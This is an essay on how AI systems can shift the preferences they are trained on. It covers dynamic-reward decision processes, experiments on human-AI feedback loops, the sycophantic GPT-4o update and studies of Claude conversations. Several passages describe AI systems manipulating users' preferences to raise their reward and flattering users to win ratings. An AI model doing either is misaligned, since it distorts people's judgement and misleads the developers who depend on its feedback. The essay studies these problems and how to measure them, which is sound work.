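The penalty weights three sets of preferences equally, but nothing in the data requires those weights. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) asked whether any general rule for choosing among preferences gives acceptable results.

They started from the Markov decision process, the standard model of decisions made in sequence. At each step, a system in some state of the world takes an action, which leads to a new state and earns a reward. A *dynamic-reward* Markov decision process adds the state of the person who does the evaluating. It consists of

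- a set S of states of the world
- a set Θ of the person's possible cognitive states, which include preferences, beliefs and moods
- a set A of actions
- a rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) for how likely an action *a* is to lead from the current states *s* and *θ* to the new states *s′* and *θ′*
- a reward function R_θ for each cognitive state *θ*.

One action can change both the world and the person. Each reward function covers every situation, including those where the person's cognitive state is different, because people have opinions about how others should treat them if they change. The process doesn't specify which reward function to use.

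In the simplest example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, or keeps him one. Doing nothing returns him to his original state. He values the two actions as follows:

| Bob's preferences | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| As a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system maximises total reward, scoring each step by Bob's preferences at that step. Over two steps, showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 = 0, and doing nothing earns 20. Over three steps, showing him conspiracy theories earns 100 and doing nothing earns 30, so the best plan is to convert him. Over ten steps, conversion earns 800, although the same ten steps are worth −1,000 by Bob's original preferences.

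Carroll and colleagues prove that this result holds beyond these particular numbers, for a simple class of processes in which preferences change once and irreversibly. If the average reward after the change can exceed the best average without it, then over a long enough period the best plan is to cause the change.

Another example has the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but she is glad of it once she has energy. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob. No rule that uses only the numbers can match both judgments.

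### How eight objectives compare

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences count. Besides Bob and Diana, they considered Derek, an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would be unhappy as one. An assistant can motivate him to write poetry, but he then wishes it hadn't. In a fourth example, a feed can show news or clickbait. Clickbait pleases the user at first but leaves them disillusioned with the recommendations.

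The table shows the best plan under seven of the objectives for a person the system has not yet influenced. The clickbait results are for plans of one or two steps. When several plans tie for best, the table shows the one the researchers judged least desirable.

| Preferences that judge each step | Bob | Derek | Clickbait | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current ones | Convert | Leave alone | Clickbait at the last step | Nudge |
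| Final ones | Convert | Push into poetry | News | Nudge |
| Initial ones | Leave alone | Push into poetry | Clickbait | Leave alone |
| Those under natural drift | Leave alone | Push into poetry | Clickbait | Leave alone |
| Current ones, planning one step ahead | Leave alone | Push into poetry | Clickbait | Leave alone |
| Current ones, with influence forbidden | Leave alone | Leave alone | News | Leave alone |
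| All of them, each with a veto | Leave alone | Leave alone | News | Leave alone |

Under the eighth objective, the designer picks one set of preferences in advance, and the results depend on the pick.

Each of the first five objectives in the table permits influence that seems unwanted in at least one case. Planning only one step ahead prevents Bob's conversion but encourages clickbait, whose harms come later. YouTube explored longer planning periods partly to avoid clickbait.

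In these examples, the last two objectives avoid unwanted influence only by never acting on anyone. The veto rule allows a plan only if it is at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among those plans, the system picks one that can't be made better by one set of preferences without becoming worse by another. The rule blocks the nudge because of Diana's preferences when she is tired, and the conspiracy theories because of Bob's original preferences. It does allow action in a fifth example, about how much water a man drinks. There the assistant may make him more anxious about dehydration, a result the researchers found hard to judge.

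Both objectives also require a definition of inaction. A feed has to show something, so in the clickbait example the researchers counted showing news as inaction, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary.

### The case for initial preferences

One advantage of using initial preferences is that the system cannot have produced them. A company can try to record them before its system has any effect. People also sometimes want their present preferences to bind them later. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget this and order fast food. If the assistant always followed her latest request, her earlier instruction to refuse would have been pointless.

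But a system that maximises reward as judged by people's initial preferences can keep them from changing. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the company recorded his preferences, the system would get the most reward by keeping him one, and by converting him again if he recovered. Recording his preferences again later might not help, because he would probably ask for more conspiracy theories.

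Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a milder form of this problem, in which an assistant keeps updating its record of the user but lags behind. Leaving out random exploration and the influence of other people, their equations are

M(t+1) = (1 − λ) · M(t) + λ · V(t)

V(t+1) = V(t) + α · (M(t) − V(t)) + w · (E(t) − V(t))

V is the user's values, M is the assistant's model of them, and E is the values that would serve the user best in present conditions. The assistant learns from the user at rate λ and pulls V towards M with strength α, while experience pulls V towards E with strength *w*.

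If conditions change at a steady speed *v*, it follows that the user eventually trails behind E by

(v/w) · (1 + α/λ)

Without the assistant, the gap would be v/w. With α at 0.2, the assistant makes the gap five times as large if it learns slowly (λ = 0.05), but only twice as large if λ is 0.2. The assistant slows the user's adaptation even though it has no goal of its own and only reflects what the user used to value. The model also assumes that people use an assistant more when its model of them is accurate. People may therefore keep relying on the assistant when both they and it have fallen behind, which Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap.

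They conclude that alignment that adapts may be preferable to static alignment. This follows partly from the assumption that conditions determine which values are best, so people are worse off when their values lag behind changing conditions. The assistant in the model can keep people at their past values but cannot lead them to new ones. The model therefore shows how anchoring people to their past values could harm them, but not what it could protect them from.

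Initial preferences may also be less definite than they seem. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form preferences while being asked about them. Their answers depend on whether they have to choose between options, rate them or price them. More people favour a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive it than when they hear how many die, even if the probabilities are identical. A company that recorded initial preferences would therefore have to decide which way of asking reveals them.

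### The case for natural drift

People's preferences change even without a recommender as they get older, make friends and follow the news. A baseline of natural drift accounts for this by attributing to the system only the difference between people's preferences with it and what they would have been without it. A randomised trial defines an effect the same way, so defenders of natural drift can argue that it is the only baseline that measures the system's influence rather than the passage of time.

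Nobody can observe how the preferences of a person who used the system would have changed without it. A trial's control group can be used to estimate the average change without the system, but penalizing the system for shifting each user's preferences requires an estimate for that user. The system may also influence the control group indirectly if people in that group get ideas from friends who use the system.

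Random recommendations are only a rough substitute. They keep the company's aims out of the selection, which is a good reason to use them, but they still expose people to things they would never have looked for. Kanwal and Tran argue that no system that structures interaction is neutral. They also cite evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Clicking on random videos could therefore change people's tastes too.

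Natural drift can be a poor standard even when it is known. Someone may use a chatbot for therapy because they want to change in ways they wouldn't on their own. Carroll and colleagues point out that an objective based on natural drift excludes improvements to people's preferences beyond what would have happened anyway.

### The case for later endorsement

The best argument for favouring people's later preferences is that experience teaches them things they couldn't have known beforehand. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences change both what people know and who they are. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user, Charlie. The chatbot might encourage unhealthy thought patterns that Charlie approved of at first, even if he would otherwise have come to question them, so his later judgement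 seems the better guide.

But the system may have produced the later judgement. In another version of Alice's story, training the assistant for her future satisfaction leads it to soothe her worries about her health instead of encouraging her to eat better. She ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise in which people weigh the values of their past, present and future selves. How well this works depends on the weights. If Bob's original preferences and his preferences as a conspiracy theorist count equally, showing him conspiracy theories is worth 0 per step and doing nothing is worth −45, so the system should convert him. To prevent this, his original preferences need about 65% of the weight.

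The calculation also assumes that a reward of 100 means the same to both versions of Bob. If the original Bob could prevent his conversion by reporting a stronger dislike, the converted Bob could counter by reporting a stronger liking, and neither would have a reason to stop.

More recent proposals focus less on when someone held a preference than on how they came to hold it. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates legitimate changes, which a system should take into account, from illegitimate ones, which its developers might want to ignore. A later judgement that reflects more careful thought, for example, would be legitimate. Kanwal and Tran include later endorsement among their criteria, but they also want people's preferences to develop coherently, rest on accurate information and be free from manipulation, and they want the process to leave people more capable of acting under uncertainty.

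This approach can distinguish Diana from Bob, which was not possible from the numbers. Diana probably knows that the trainer nudged her and why, and would still be glad of it. If Bob's new preferences depend on false claims, he might abandon them after learning how the system selected its content and what evidence it left out. Finding out would require telling him this, because until then he and Diana would both report being satisfied.

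## Is there still human data that the models have not shaped?

Researchers who measure an AI system's influence compare people under that influence with people they assume are free of it. A company that trains a model on human answers similarly assumes that the model has not shaped those answers. Both assumptions were safe when few people used AI systems. Now that hundreds of millions do, it is hard to find out what a whole population would want without these systems, just as it is for one person.

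How much this matters depends on how much a model picks up from people and how much people pick up from the model. Glickman and Sharot (2024) measured both in experiments with 1,401 participants, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*.

### How a slight bias became a large one

Fifty people looked at 100 arrays of 12 faces, each for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were more sad, but people gave that answer 53% of the time. The bias fell from about 7 percentage points in the first quarter of the trials to about 2 afterwards, so people seem to have corrected themselves with practice.

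The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new arrays, again half of each kind. The network classified 65% of them as more sad. To find out why it exaggerated, the researchers trained it again on other sets of labels:

| Labels used in training | Labels that were correct | Bias in the labels | Bias of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| True averages | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
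| True averages, with 3% switched | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| People's answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random labels, slightly more of them "sad" | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

The network exaggerated more when the labels were noisier. When labels have nothing to do with the faces and 53% of them are "more sad", a network that always answers "more sad" matches 53% of the labels, while one that gives this answer at random 53% of the time would match only 50.2%. Training for accuracy therefore favours the exaggeration. The network trained on people's answers was also right slightly more often than the people were (66% against 63%), so a developer who checked only accuracy would have seen an improvement.

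Next, 50 new people did the task. On their own, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more arrays, and after each answer they saw the network's answer and could change theirs. When the network's answer differed from theirs, they switched a third of the time. More importantly, their first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's answer for that array, were "more sad" 56% of the time on average. That share rose from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last.

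Glickman and Sharot repeated the procedure with people in place of the network. A second group studied the first group's answers and then judged new arrays, and a third group saw the second group's answers. The second group answered "more sad" 55% of the time, not significantly more often than the first group. In other versions, the researchers misinformed the last group about whose answers it was seeing.

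| Whose answers people saw | What the researchers told them | Switched after a disagreement | "More sad" first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's | They come from an AI | 33% | 51% rising to 61% |
| The network's | They come from a person | 17% | 51% rising to 55% |
| Other people's | They come from an AI | 32% | 49% rising to 55% |
| Other people's | They come from a person | 11% | No significant rise |

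Whether people yielded immediately depended mostly on the label, but what they learned over time also depended on the network's stronger bias.

People can also learn from an accurate system. In a second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving from left to right, and worked with three simple algorithms in turn. One was always right, one was about 25 points too high, and one was right on average but erratic. The biased algorithm raised people's own estimates by about 2 points, and the accurate one cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Relative to where people started, these two effects were equally large, but participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. Researchers therefore can't rely on people's own reports to find those who haven't been influenced.

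### A chain is not yet a loop

The face experiment gives a rough idea of how strong a feedback loop might be. The first group's bias of 3.1 points grew to 15.3 points in the network, about five times as much. The network's bias then moved the last group by 6.4 points on average and by 11.5 points in the last block, which is 0.4 to 0.75 times the network's own bias. Multiplying the two ratios, as in the two-equation model, gives a loop gain between 2 and 4. At that strength, the bias would grow with every round of retraining until nearly every array counted as sad.

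But Glickman and Sharot measured the two links of the loop separately, so the gain is a projection from the two. In the core design, every stage used new people, and the last group's answers were not used to train another network. No published experiment appears to have trained a model on such answers and then shown the result to people again. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, write that biased decisions return to the training data and make each new model more biased, but they don't test this.

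The real gain may fall as the bias grows. The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy, and people who have all learned from the same network may answer more consistently. They may also notice the bias once it is large enough. Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite hiring experiments in which people copied the racial preferences of a moderately biased system almost exactly but pushed back when the bias was extreme.

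Other chain experiments have left out the same step. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes an experiment with chains of eight players, each of whom saw the previous player's solution to a problem. In half the chains, the second player was an algorithm and the rest were people, so the algorithm received nothing from the people who came after it.

The missing experiment would not be hard to run with the faces task. Researchers could start two chains with the same network, retrain it on each new group's answers in one chain, and leave it unchanged in the other. After a few rounds, the difference between the two chains would be the added effect of feedback.

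### Ratings from flattered users

Outside the laboratory, people's reactions can reach a model through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath a chatbot's answers. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Researchers call the tendency to agree with and flatter users *sycophancy*.

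According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal to reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

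OpenAI had run an A/B test before the release, and the users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users. The test correctly measured the new model's one-way effect on users' approval. But the company had trained the model partly to win that approval, so the test could hardly serve as an independent check on the training. In a shorter first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

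The episode is good evidence that ratings can change a model, but weaker evidence of a full loop, because nobody has shown that earlier versions of ChatGPT had changed what the raters liked. People's reactions did eventually correct the model, through OpenAI's monitoring and a decision by its staff rather than through retraining.

The effect of flattery on people is better documented. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than other people did. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one of these (described in a preprint of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. On 7-point scales, those who got the sycophantic chatbot ended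 up about 1 point more convinced that they had been right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

A company that trained on these participants' ratings would reward the answers that made them less willing to apologise. This would happen even if their tastes never changed, because they liked the flattery from the start. The loop would strengthen itself only if flattery also changed who gives ratings or what they prefer. It seems likely to change who gives ratings, because people who enjoy a sycophantic chatbot are more inclined to come back, and people who dislike it can leave. Whether it changes what raters prefer has not been tested.

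If tastes do change, ratings could mislead a company about which answer is better. Suppose 60 of 100 users prefer a flattering answer to a frank one, but 20 of those 60 prefer it only because an earlier version of the chatbot got them used to flattery. Without that earlier version, the vote would have been 60 to 40 for the frank answer. The company sees only the votes, so it cannot know that its own chatbot changed the result.

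Telling people about the problem doesn't seem to protect them. The Decoder reports that, in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people were just as affected when they knew the advice came from an AI. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested stronger warnings on 2,610 people, including a banner saying that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. It found that the labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

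### What users of Claude rated highly

Evidence from everyday use supports the same conclusion. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. The researchers looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. They call this *disempowerment potential*, and say "potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the person's values are or what happened afterwards.

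To protect privacy, a language model classified the conversations. In a check, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of human ratings on a four-level scale. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort someone's view of reality. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment. Sycophantic validation was the most common way Claude could distort someone's view of reality, and users often sought it out and built on it.

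Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. A model trained to predict which answers are helpful, honest and harmless didn't reliably correct for this, and sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher.

Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, and said that the words had not been theirs. Someone who rates an answer straight away can't take such regret into account. But the high ratings don't prove that users were misled, because, as Sharma and colleagues point out, people may have a robust desire to defer to someone else.

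In the feedback data, the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. A feedback loop through ratings would produce such a rise, but so would a change in who chose to give feedback, or growing trust in AI for other reasons. The researchers don't attribute the rise to any particular model.

### Words that people take from chatbots

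Text is a second route back to the models, since companies train them on what people publish. *Machine Speech, Human Speech* (Mezeklieva, 2026) reviews evidence that people have taken up chatbots' vocabulary. The best-known example is the verb "delve", whose frequency in major scholarly databases rose by more than 1,500% between 2022 and 2024. Chatbots may have written many of those sentences, so the rise alone is weak evidence that people's own vocabulary has changed. Speech is more informative. In unscripted conversations and academic talks, the use of words that ChatGPT favours grew by roughly 25% to 50% a year after its release.

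Then "delve" became notorious as a sign of machine writing, and its use fell, while less conspicuous words that chatbots favour, such as "significant", kept rising. A researcher who tracked only "delve" might conclude that chatbots' influence on writers was fading, even though chatbots caused part of the fall. If some writers took up a word while others dropped it, an average over all writers could also hide the influence.

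Mezeklieva tested this kind of avoidance in an experiment that comes closer to a closed loop than the faces task. Each participant edited a news article to make it read as more human and less like a language model's output, then passed it to the next participant. A simulated model supposedly incorporated the earlier participants' editing strategies. Participants found further changes to make in every planned round. Their vocabulary became steadily less varied, but their sentence complexity showed no comparable trend. People who try to sound unlike a chatbot therefore don't produce uninfluenced language either.

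It is hard to estimate how much of the text on the web was written by machines, because doing so requires telling machine text from human text, and Mezeklieva argues that neither people nor automated detectors do this reliably. Glickman and Sharot cite an estimate of 15 billion AI-generated images online. Even a perfect detector of machine text would miss sentences that people wrote themselves using words they picked up from a chatbot.

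### How this differs from model collapse

Model collapse is a better-known problem with training data, and it can occur without any change in people. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and co-authors reported in *Nature* that language models degrade when each is trained on text generated by the previous one. Rare things disappear first. For example, a word that makes up one in a thousand words of the original text has a 37% chance of being absent from a 1,000-word sample. If it is absent, a model trained only on that sample could never use the word, and such losses add up over many generations of models.

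Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that this happens when synthetic text replaces the original data, and that keeping the original data alongside the new prevents it. In their analysis of linear regression, a simple kind of model, the error grows by the same amount in every generation if new data replace the old, but never exceeds about 1.64 times the first model's error if the data accumulate. This largely answers the concern about collapse, since developers don't need to discard their old data.

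*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind that ran for ten generations. In each generation, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the same original model on them. The experiment did not include people who read the text and changed their own writing in response.

When a feedback loop runs through people, all of the new data can be real human writing. Keeping the original data helps here too, because it dilutes the feedback, much as data from outside the loop do in performative prediction. But the original data only record what people wrote before chatbots existed. To treat new text as independent evidence, a developer needs to know what people would be writing today without chatbots, and the original data don't show that.

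### What a control group can still measure

A randomised trial that gives some people an extra hour with a chatbot still measures the effect of that hour, even if everyone in the trial has used chatbots for years. But it misses the effect chatbots have already had, which can be much larger. Suppose chatbots have raised support for some policy from 40% to 50%, and further use would raise it only to 51%. A trial today would find an effect of 1 percentage point and miss the earlier 10.

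Another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments may have this problem. They asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photos of financial managers, and 85% of the results were white men. Participants chose which of six people, each of a different race or gender, was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after seeing such images for 1.5 seconds at a time. The share who picked the white man rose from 32% to 38%, while a control group that saw abstract patterns showed no significant change. But some participants had probably seen AI-generated images of professionals before the experiment, so the initial 32% may already have included some influence from them.

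The faces task is less vulnerable to this, because few people had encountered an AI that judged the average mood of 12 faces. It also has a right answer. Exactly half the arrays were more sad than happy, so the researchers could measure bias against the truth instead of against the judgments of uninfluenced people. Researchers can do the same for factual questions, but not for political opinions or tastes, which have no right answer.

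People who avoid AI may still be influenced by it through other people. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) compared populations made up only of people with populations that had started with machine players among them. Each generation learned from the one before. The mixed populations earned about 405 more points of reward in the first generation after the machines and about 229 more in the fourth, so more than half the advantage survived three further handovers between people. The influence was useful in this case, but a bias might spread in the same way.

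### Old archives and unexposed people

Text written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is free of its influence, though not of the influence of search engines and recommenders. It works best as a baseline for things that would otherwise have stayed the same. The evidence on "delve" is persuasive because the frequency of such words had been fairly stable for decades and then jumped. Opinions about immigration or a president change for many reasons, so using 2021 as the baseline would mean attributing all of those changes to chatbots.

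Researchers can improve the comparison by adding words that chatbots don't favour. If the use of those words rose by 5% over the same period and the use of favoured words rose by 30%, the chatbots' influence is more likely to be around 25 percentage points than 30. This assumes that both sets of words would have followed the same trend without chatbots, and that writers did not drop some words to make room for others.

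An archive used for training is independent of chatbots but increasingly out of date. A model trained only on old text would know nothing of recent events. It would also reflect people's earlier values, which has the drawback of anchoring people to their past preferences.

A company could instead look for people who don't use chatbots. These people are likely to differ from users in age, education and attitudes to technology, and they still talk to users and read what users write. Asking users to abstain for a while may not help much. Scientific American reports on research in which people continued to reproduce an AI's bias after they stopped working with it, and in the X trial, switching the algorithm off did not undo the effect of switching it on.

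If a company hired unexposed people to rate its chatbot's answers, they would also soon become exposed, because they would have to read the answers. In the faces experiment, 300 trials were enough to shift people's own judgments by about 11 points. A company could limit this by replacing its raters often and giving more weight to their earliest ratings, but new raters may be less skilled. In the same experiment, people who worked without any AI were most biased at the start.

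### Provenance records and staggered releases

A provenance record shows where a piece of data came from, such as whether a person or a model wrote a text. Such records would help a lot against model collapse, because developers could use them to exclude machine-written text or limit its share of the training data. They would help less with influence that passes through people, because an essay by someone a model has influenced would still be correctly recorded as human-written.

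To be useful against feedback, the record would have to include what the person had seen beforehand. A company can partly do this for ratings, because it knows which version of its model produced the answer and may know how long the user has been using the chatbot. It could then compare the ratings of new and long-standing users. If long-standing users liked flattery more, this would be a first sign that the model had changed their tastes, although people who like flattery may also be more likely to keep using the chatbot.

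Keeping a full record of what someone has read and which chatbots they have consulted would seriously invade their privacy. Privacy restrictions already limited Sharma and colleagues to single conversations, so they couldn't link a flattering answer to a rating the same person gave later.

A company can create a comparison group by staggering a release, giving a new model to some randomly chosen users first and to the others later. This amounts to a longer A/B test. It might have helped with the GPT-4o update, which went out to all users within two days, but only if OpenAI had measured something other than approval, such as whether people later regretted following the model's advice.

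The waiting group would still be using the previous model, so the comparison would measure the difference between two versions, not the overall influence of chatbots. The comparison would also be short. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in just under a year, roughly one every ten weeks. If each update has to reach everyone before the next one arrives, researchers can detect effects that appear within weeks, but not slow changes in how people write or what they believe.

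A company could keep some users on an old version for years, but those users would miss improvements and safety fixes, and they would still read what everyone else wrote with the new one. To measure effects that spread between people, the company would have to stagger the release by country or language instead of by user, and keep each region's training data separate, as in the A/B tests described earlier. With so few regions to compare, the estimate would probably be imprecise.
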